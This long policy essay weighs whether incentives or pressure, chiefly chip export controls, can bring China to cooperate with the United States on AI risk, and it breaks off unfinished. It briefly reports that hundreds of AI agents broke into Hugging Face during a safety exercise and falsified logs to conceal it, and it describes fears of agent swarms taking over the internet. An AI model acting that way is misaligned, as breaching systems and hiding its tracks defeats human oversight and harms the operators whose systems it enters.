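# Can China Be Brought to Cooperate on AI Risk by Incentives Rather Than Pressure?

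## What cooperation on AI risk would mean, and where the talks stand

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials and researchers in both countries worry that such models could break into the computer systems of hospitals or banks, cause a military crisis to get out of hand, or begin to act outside effective human direction, which specialists call loss of control (in Chinese, *shikong*). A model from one country can do damage in the other, so the United States has a stake in how the Chinese government and Chinese companies handle the technology. It can apply pressure or offer something in return, but it may find that neither has much effect and that China accepts limits only where Chinese leaders and companies want them for their own reasons.

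Coercion means changing a state's conduct by imposing or threatening penalties. The main American tool is export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These chips supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Inducement means changing a state's conduct by offering a benefit that depends on the change. Reassurance means showing restraint or openness to convince a rival that nobody will exploit its cooperation. It need not involve giving the rival anything of value. If it works, it does so by changing what the rival expects to happen after it complies.

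In practice, incentives are harder to separate from pressure and trade. The US government lets the chip designer Nvidia sell China its second-tier H200 processor under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Those sales are an incentive rather than ordinary trade only if the licences depend on something China does about AI risk. To Washington, an offer to lift export controls in return for safety rules looks like a benefit, but a Chinese official who thinks the controls were illegitimate to begin with may see it as a demand for concessions in return for ending a harm.

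### Four levels of cooperation

Cooperation can range from a telephone hotline to foreign inspectors in data centres. These possibilities fall into four levels, which differ in what China would have to give up.

| Level | What China would do | What it would cost China |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Share views on the dangers and warn the United States of serious incidents | Officials' time, and some embarrassment or lost secrecy when a Chinese system fails |
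| Parallel rules | Adopt safety rules at home that resemble American ones | A burden on Chinese companies, though the government can rewrite the rules whenever it likes |
| Reciprocal limits | Hold back some development on condition that the United States does the same | Lost capability, and the risk that the United States cheats |
| Checked limits | Accept the same restraint and let the other side confirm it | All of that, plus foreign access to sites, chips or records |

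The hardest step is moving from parallel rules to reciprocal limits. A government that makes its companies test models before release still decides how fast those companies go. Under reciprocal limits, such as an agreement on pacing (deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI), it gives up some of that speed in return for only a promise that the other side has slowed down too. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, makes that promise more credible, but it also lets a rival look inside facilities that may serve the armed forces.

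The levels rank measures by how much governments must give up, and a measure that requires little can still be valuable. For example, a warning that stops one government from mistaking a runaway program for an attack might do more good than an ambitious pledge that nobody can check.

Promises about how armies use AI fit this scheme only roughly, because they restrict how soldiers use a system but not how it is developed. When each government states a rule for its own forces and neither inspects the other, each gives up about as much as it would under parallel rules, so the military promises below count as parallel rules here.

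### Geneva and Lima, 2024

High-level talks on the dangers of AI began in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. Its account draws on four people who attended the next round, in Geneva in May 2024. A large American delegation arrived there with high hopes and raised the danger of runaway AI. The Chinese delegates treated the concern as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing regarded as another American effort to hold China back.

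Participants and officials have since explained the failure in different ways. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less taken than the Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can, so talk of extreme risks seemed a bit abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that the indifference was real. He thinks China has fallen behind because it lacks compute, not because it made a strategic choice to stay out of the race, and that Chinese technologists follow American developments closely.

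The Chinese delegation in Geneva would have behaved the same way whether it did not believe in the danger, suspected a trap or simply wanted chips. The meeting is therefore poor evidence for choosing between these explanations, particularly as Sullivan and Remler both served on the American side. The talks barely reached the level of exchange, as the two governments aired their views but produced no warning system or rule.

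Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could do something together on AI. Like parallel rules, the agreement required little of either government. Each stated a principle for its own nuclear forces, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. It is hard to imagine a leader in Beijing or Washington who wants to hand a launch decision to a machine, and the agreement did not limit the development of frontier AI. Still, it showed that Chinese leaders would agree to a restriction on AI when it was narrow, applied equally to both sides and concerned a danger they already recognised.

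The incoming Trump administration did not build on it. Sullivan says he urged the new team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

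### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The American position shifted because of Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic unveiled in spring 2026. Officials and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and hospitals. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump travelled to China in May. Before the trip, a senior US official said the form of such a channel was still undecided.

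*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at that summit to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. This was only an agreement to talk. Former US officials cited by Chow defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. Some of the American wariness comes from earlier negotiations. The Los Angeles Times recalls China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber negotiations of the Obama years, which produced agreements that Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. It also describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind.

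The first session of the new round took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, presided, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official Chinese description, "candid, in-depth and constructive", and described the session as part of wider trade consultations. Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the officials had resumed where they "left off in Beijing".

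The people in charge of AI risk on both sides also negotiate over tariffs. They can therefore trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another, but a dispute over soybeans or chips can also delay the safety talks.

The summit ended on 26 September. The two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The two governments also agreed to hold regular talks. The White House named these the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Trump and Xi agreed to use it, according to Stan's *US and China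 agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), but Beijing calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue. He added that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI worldwide, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump, by contrast, said at the time of the September meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes.

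All of this belongs to the level of exchange, and even there the agreed channel still needs a lot of work. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked specialists what the channel might be used for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate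 attacks, and said that anything involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo added that before either government can warn the other, it needs a system that makes its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments then need a common threshold for passing a report on. Such a hotline would take little diplomacy to set up, but officials can't share incidents that companies keep to themselves. The hotline therefore depends on domestic regulation, which belongs to the level of parallel rules.

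Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows. He said the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in the talks as a way for each government to understand the risks and build confidence.

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

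In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen in November, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised this as a plan to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is still only exchange, but two governments that test models in the same way are closer to having similar rules. A week after the speech, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), from the small news site EconoTimes, found no public information on who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

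Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the main technology disputes unresolved.

The two governments have given different accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That account does not mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on super intelligence,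 without describing any mechanism the leaders had agreed on.

The American account of the Shenzhen meeting came a day later, in interviews and a press conference, and is more specific. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Trump told reporters the same day about "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, collected these remarks and asked the White House for details, but had no reply before publication. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement on military AI. It is unclear whether the White House issued a written summary of the meeting,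 but if it did, VOA's report implies that the summary did not include this agreement.

Xi's phrase about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. If Bessent's account is accurate, the result is a set of parallel rules, like Lima. It would cover far more than Lima, which dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that wider scope makes it harder to define. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

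Both militaries have reasons to interpret the promise loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. In the United States, Frudd notes, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and two bills to protect human judgement in military AI have not passed.

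Trump also declared at the APEC meeting that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This is consistent with his talk of moderate regulations if he accepts an understanding between two leaders but rejects rules from an international body. The Chinese government wants the United Nations to have the central role. The two positions therefore have fairly little in common, at present just the bilateral talks.

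It is uncertain whether those talks took place in November as planned. 聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, but it named no source. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business magazine on what the dialogue should discuss next, said the next session was due that month but did not say it had happened. As of 4 December, no news report in English or Chinese appeared to have recorded one. This may suggest that the session did not take place, because China does publicize some of its meetings with the US. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade in Beijing* (2026) shows that when a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, China's commerce ministry announced it the next day.

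The most likely explanation is a delay, though the officials may have met quietly or may count their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised round. 聯合新聞網 reported the agreed deadline as the fourth quarter, while the White House had said November, so a December session would meet the later deadline.

As of December 4, there had been no new developments on AI that month. On December 1, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States sought "strategic stability" with China, not its strangulation. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports his remarks alongside a growing series of military contacts. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington in early November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. A memorandum on preventing accidents remains unfinished,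 partly because US administration officials disagree about it.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AI will have to share the agenda with trade, since AsiaOne reports that the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are also left to that meeting. Ng notes that the truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Beijing's choice as an inequality

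Three years of talks have produced no reciprocal limits, let alone limits that the other side can check. A simple calculation helps show why reaching such limits is hard and what might make it easier. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates about China.

Suppose that Chinese leaders compare two courses, racing ahead with frontier AI or accepting a deal in which both countries hold back. Racing is worth

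pW − qL

where p is the chance that China takes the lead, W the value of the lead, q the chance of a catastrophe if the race goes on, and L the loss that the catastrophe would bring. The deal is worth

T − q′L − dE

where T is whatever the United States gives China in return, q′ is the lower chance of catastrophe under the deal, d is the chance that the United States cheats, and E is the harm to China if it does. China prefers the deal when

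T − q′L − dE > pW − qL

W is 100 and L is 500 throughout. In the starting case, China has a 30 per cent chance of winning the lead and sees a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which the deal would cut to 2 per cent. Nobody expects cheating, and the United States offers nothing. Racing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.05 × 500, which is 5, and the deal is worth −0.02 × 500, which is −10. China therefore races, even though the deal would make it safer. The other rows of the table vary the terms of this case.

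| Case | p | q | q′ | dE | T | Racing | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| The United States offers a benefit | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Pressure cuts China's chance of the lead | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −15 | −10 |
| The same pressure also breeds distrust | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 10 | 0 | −15 | −20 |
| China sees more danger in racing | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −15 | −10 |

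Inducement works by raising T, the benefit China gets from cooperating. At 15, China is indifferent between cooperating and racing, and above that it prefers to cooperate. The kind of benefit also matters to the United States, because if it supplies advanced chips and the deal later collapses, China resumes the race with a better chance of winning.

Pressure lowers p, China's chance of gaining the lead. If export controls or other measures cut it to 10 per cent, racing is worth −15 to China, and the deal, at −10, is better even without a payment. But a country under pressure may conclude that its rival means to keep it down whatever it signs. If China then puts the chance of American cheating at 20 per cent and the harm from it at 50, the value of the deal falls by another 10 to −20, below racing.

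Despite that reversal, pressure reduced the benefit needed to secure China's agreement from 15 to just over 5, so an offer made after pressure can be smaller here than an offer alone. With E at 50, pressure increases the benefit needed only if China puts the chance of cheating above 40 per cent. If the United States reassured China through restraint or openness, and China's estimate fell below 10 per cent, China would accept under pressure without any added benefit.

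In the last row, without pressure or payment, Chinese leaders come to believe that racing carries a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the value of racing falls to −15. The result depends on their also believing that the deal would still bring the chance down to 2 per cent. If their estimate of the risk under the deal rose in the same proportion, to 3.6 per cent, the deal would be worth −18 and China would go on racing. The leaders therefore have to think that this particular agreement would remove most of the danger they fear. They may doubt that if the agreement binds only two countries, or if either can evade it.

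The inequality leaves out a good deal. It treats China as a single actor, though a company's gains and losses may differ from the state's. The danger of the race also depends on what American developers do, as well as Chinese ones. Verification lowers d, but it requires China to give up some secrecy, and that loss must be subtracted from T. Even so, the inequality fits the record in one respect. Incident warnings and promises about nuclear launch or military command don't change China's chance of taking the lead, so China could accept them without added incentives and without trusting the United States very far.

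Disagreements about China policy are mostly about which of these terms anyone can change. Advocates of pressure think that the United States can hold p down and that Beijing will negotiate seriously only when it has little hope of winning. Advocates of a bargain focus on T. A third group expects evidence, incidents and contact between technical experts to change what Chinese leaders believe about q and q′. The Chinese government asks for relations based on respect, fairness and equality. This bears mainly on d, because a country that expects equal treatment has less reason to fear that it alone will be bound.

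## The view that pressure must come first

Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In May 2026, shortly before Trump flew to Beijing, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any safety talks with China should be accompanied by an all-out effort to cut China off from American AI technology. He accepts that the two countries have a common interest, since a terrorist who built a biological weapon with the help of an AI model could kill people in both, and he thinks that in the long run only cooperation can deal with such dangers. But he believes that China will not negotiate in good faith while it hopes to catch up, so the United States must first take that hope away.

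### Why talks alone would fail

McGuire argues that Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States than about what a terrorist might do with a dangerous model. He estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by eight months, and says Beijing believes it can close this capability gap. If it did, China could take customers from American companies and threaten the United States with AI-assisted cyberattacks. He thinks this is why Beijing is running what he calls an aggressive campaign to steal American AI technology, through chip smuggling and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

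A government with these priorities will treat safety talks as one more way to get technology. As evidence, McGuire cites the Geneva talks, which turned to export controls. He says the United States had sent technical experts and China had sent diplomats.

He also expects Chinese leaders to see any limit on their AI as a form of arms control, which they distrust. Leading strategists in the Chinese military have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline. China has also never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. McGuire says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until that crisis frightened both governments in October 1962. The next year they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

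He does not see the Lima promise on nuclear weapons as a precedent. He calls it sensible, but thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both governments would give up the advantages of AI. The wider military promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen is a weak counterexample, because an army can keep a person involved and still use as much AI as it likes.

### Three options

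McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that China keeps its promises and does not use its new capabilities against American interests. It could leave things as they are and wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to do what the missile crisis did. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls to widen the American lead. He rejects the first two as gambles, one on Chinese goodwill and the other on a catastrophe.

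McGuire argues that under maximum pressure China would both sign an agreement and keep it. If Chinese leaders saw a wide and rapidly growing gap between American and Chinese AI, and considered American AI a grave threat to their security, they would want limits on it and could get them only by negotiating. They would value even modest limits, and they would have little leverage in the talks. China would comply because it expected superior American models to expose any cheating and feared what the United States would do next. Until then, McGuire would confine any dialogue to safety and keep export controls off the agenda. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

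The claim about compliance faces a problem that McGuire himself raises: nobody could verify an agreement with China today. A bigger lead would not put inspectors into Chinese data centres. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering questions about recipes, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The detection McGuire has in mind would presumably come from American models breaking into Chinese networks. That might work, but the agreement would then depend on the capability that China had signed it to contain.

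### Could the gap grow to two years?

McGuire says much tighter controls could widen the gap from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He also says AI models double in capability every four months. "Capability" is a loose term here, but at that rate the leading models would be four times as capable with an eight-month gap and sixty-four times as capable with a twenty-four-month gap.

He thinks this is possible because China makes so few chips. He expects it to produce about 2 per cent of the AI computing power of US firms in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes Claude, relies on a narrower forecast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

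Chinese companies can use far more compute than China makes. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a newsletter article from December 2026, the top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Chinese laboratories therefore have about 6 per cent of the American total. This is only roughly comparable with McGuire's 2 per cent, which covers a single year's production. Still, much of the difference must come from the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent through the loopholes he wants to close.

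The same article provides figures for checking his forecast. It draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about thirteen months. Distillation then recovers about half of that for China, which leaves a gap close to the one observers see today. If every doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months, each adds about three and a quarter, since sixteen is four doublings. If China had to rely on its own chips, at 2 per cent of the American total, the advantage would be fiftyfold and the lead about eighteen months. A lead of twenty-four months would require an advantage of roughly 170 to one.

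On these assumptions, McGuire's lower figure is reasonable, provided that the United States stops nearly all the smuggling, renting of compute abroad and distillation. The higher figure requires a further advantage, which might come from AI models doing more of the research on their successors. Anthropic suggests that the side with more compute should then also discover better methods faster, which would extend its lead further.

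Distillation may be the hardest of these channels to close. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning from users, and that, according to Anthropic's own early evidence, this and other safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But the company expects attackers to find ways round them. When a model writes code, customers can still see the steps it takes, and a Chinese company can learn from those.

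### Amodei's plan to spend the lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants a bigger American lead, but he wants to use up much of it by slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

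He therefore proposes pacing, in which companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Pacing does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

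His requests on China itself are close to McGuire's. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, and he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

Amodei argues, according to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. The United States can't slow down for that long with a lead of eight months, but it could with the lead of twelve to twenty-four months that Anthropic, in its May paper, hopes to lock in. Export controls would therefore give the United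 States the time it needs to slow down.

Chinese cooperation matters because American precautions cannot make Chinese laboratories careful. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.) The Toda Peace Institute uses the same point against Amodei, arguing that a loss of control would not spare countries outside a coalition of democracies, and that verification and legitimacy will both be hard to achieve under a scheme that leaves out much of the world.

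Amodei does propose agreements with China. The New Indian Express describes four levels, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause. A middle level is a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors, which he models on the Soviet-American SALT agreements on missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody has an instrument that measures how fast an AI is improving itself.

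McGuire and Amodei ask for the same export controls, but they would use the resulting lead in incompatible ways. McGuire wants to keep the lead large so that China will negotiate and then honor its commitments. Amodei would let it shrink while companies work on safety. If the United States used up its whole lead this way, it would negotiate with China from near equality, and McGuire expects it would then get nothing.

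ChinaTalk suggests that American laboratories could delay releasing new models without losing much of their lead. Chinese laboratories progress partly by copying the outputs of American ones and waiting for their methods and data to become cheap. If the Americans hold back new models for six months, the Chinese lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. Direct limits on American compute would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. The argument is plausible for release delays, but it depends on Chinese laboratories having few ideas of their own to fall back on, and nobody has tested it yet.

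In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei relied more on the US lead than on diplomacy. Some people object that China will not wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's reply that the United States has other means of restraining China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills that would tighten the controls. His company competes with Chinese developers for customers and would gain from such laws. This is a reason to give more weight to outside estimates of the lead, such as IFP's, though it does not make him wrong.

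### The Westinghouse reactor

The suspicion that Beijing uses cooperation to obtain technology predates the present talks. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), by Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supports it with the example of the AP1000, a nuclear reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. In 2006 China signed an agreement with the United States that put the AP1000 at the core of China's nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, *Cooperate or Compete?* says, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical, design and personal data from Westinghouse while the company was working with China. By 2020 China had a state-owned competitor, and its leaders were saying that it "made no sense" to depend on foreign technology.

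De la Bruyère and Picarsic expect the same with AI. They think Beijing would offer to cooperate on safety in return for looser controls, sign agreements that hold American companies back, break those agreements, and then ask for further concessions before it would comply.

The reactor story is weaker evidence than the committed opponents of cooperation who tell it suggest. Their account does not separate what Chinese entities stole from what Westinghouse handed over as part of the deal. The story shows bad faith only if the Chinese competitor grew mostly out of stolen technology. If it grew mostly out of technology that Westinghouse had agreed to share, the lesson is that a seller should be careful what it sells.

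A reactor sale also differs from a safety dialogue because the buyer can't build the plant without the drawings, while one government can warn another about a runaway AI agent without revealing how anyone trained it. The reactor case is a stronger argument against closer cooperation, in which engineers compare testing methods or open their models to each other, and against any bargain in which the United States offers chips in return. To that extent, it supports McGuire's rule that the talks should stick to safety.

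### Would a weaker China sign or try to escape?

McGuire assumes that a China with no hope of catching up would settle for limits on both sides, but it might instead try harder to break free, or strike before the gap became permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. He thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". China can also retaliate without fighting. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Beijing can restrict rare earth exports, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Early signs of how China would respond to such a policy are not encouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage in which the state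 newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as a plan to preserve American hegemony.

Advocates of pressure reply that China is already trying as hard as it can. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main programmes for a domestic chip industry years before the export controls began. It also expects a commanding American lead to deter aggression. The first point is a good one for chips, since a government that has spent heavily on self-sufficiency for a decade may have little effort left to add. It does not apply to Taiwan or rare earths, where China has so far held back and could stop holding back. Deterrence would be strongest once the lead was secure, but the dangerous period comes earlier, while the lead is still growing.

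Another weakness of this view, suggested by a formal model, is that a country with a poor chance of winning may keep racing if it sees little danger in doing so. The New Indian Express describes the model, which comes from a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute and treats the contest as a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win at all. In one of the four possible outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the players leave that outcome when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. The model's results depend on its assumptions, and it can't show what Xi thinks. McGuire would answer this objection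 by saying that China will see American AI as a danger.

The Cold War precedent gives him some support. In 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, the Soviets did agree to a hotline and a ban on the kinds of nuclear test that each country could detect from a distance. But the first limits on the missiles themselves came with SALT in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a weaker China might accept warnings and narrow bans well before it accepted a cap on its AI, for fear that a cap would make its inferiority permanent.

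### Why would a dominant United States limit itself?

McGuire's agreement also needs American consent. China would sign to get limits on American AI, but he does not explain why a country far in the lead would grant them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", and a president who believes that has little reason to hold back when he is winning. McGuire's plan also restricts how much the United States could concede, because he expects China to keep its word out of fear of superior American models. The United States could not accept limits strict enough to end that superiority without also removing the fear, yet China would gain almost nothing by signing if the limits left American superiority untouched.

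One reply is that the United States may lose very little through restraint. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is in compute, and estimates that the United States as a whole has nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore keep pace with China using only part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. He adds that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to accidents, through forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose no time.

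If Parrack is right, the United States can tolerate limits, but ChinaTalk concludes that it could also regulate on its own, without necessarily needing an agreement. Chinese leaders would then have no reason to make concessions in exchange for restraint that Washington had already chosen and could drop at any time.

A better reply starts from the shared interest that McGuire concedes. No lead protects Americans from a Chinese model that escapes its makers or one that a terrorist downloads. The United States cannot prevent either by restraining itself, so even a dominant United States would have reason to bargain with China. Whether an American president would accept a binding limit in return depends on how much he fears these dangers, and Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express.

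### If the dangerous systems arrive first

The capability gap can grow by at most one month per month, which would happen if Chinese progress stopped completely. A gap of eight months in December 2026 would then reach eighteen months in October 2027 at the earliest, and twenty-four in April 2028. If Chinese laboratories progressed at half the American speed, those dates would move to August 2028 and August 2029. If Amodei is right, his swarm could exist between March and September 2027.

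The United States might also build a lead and then lose it. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can distil American models or steal their weights, the trained parameters. He says American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. His main strategic argument for pacing is that it would give them time to improve their security.

Two years might not be enough either. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary. His estimate is a judgement that Amodei does not share. The disagreement matters for policy because a wide lead might be enough if safety takes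 two years, but no export control will provide a lead of ten.

McGuire could answer that a late lead is better than none, and that tighter controls would at least delay the day when China has the same dangerous systems. This is a fair defence of the controls, but it supports less well his claim that they are the way to an agreement. If dangerous systems arrive before the gap has changed Beijing's mind, the United States will be waiting for a disaster, which is the option he rejected. Lifland would try for an agreement before applying pressure. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an agreement. He would resume development and look for ways to slow China down only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and even then he would develop as slowly as possible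 without losing.

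## The view that China must be offered a bargain

McGuire and Amodei both want the United States to stay well ahead, but the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib believe that China will refuse any deal to slow AI development together that leaves it permanently in second place. Their article, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), appeared in October on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development.

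Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", summarizes the proposed exchange. The United States would give up some of its power to throttle, or hold back, Chinese AI, and in return both countries would slow down. The obvious American tool for throttling is export controls. To get China to agree, Washington would have to be ready to threaten throttling. The proposal therefore combines inducement with coercion, because it offers China relief from a harm that the United States is inflicting or could inflict. McGuire, by contrast, would keep the controls out of any talks.

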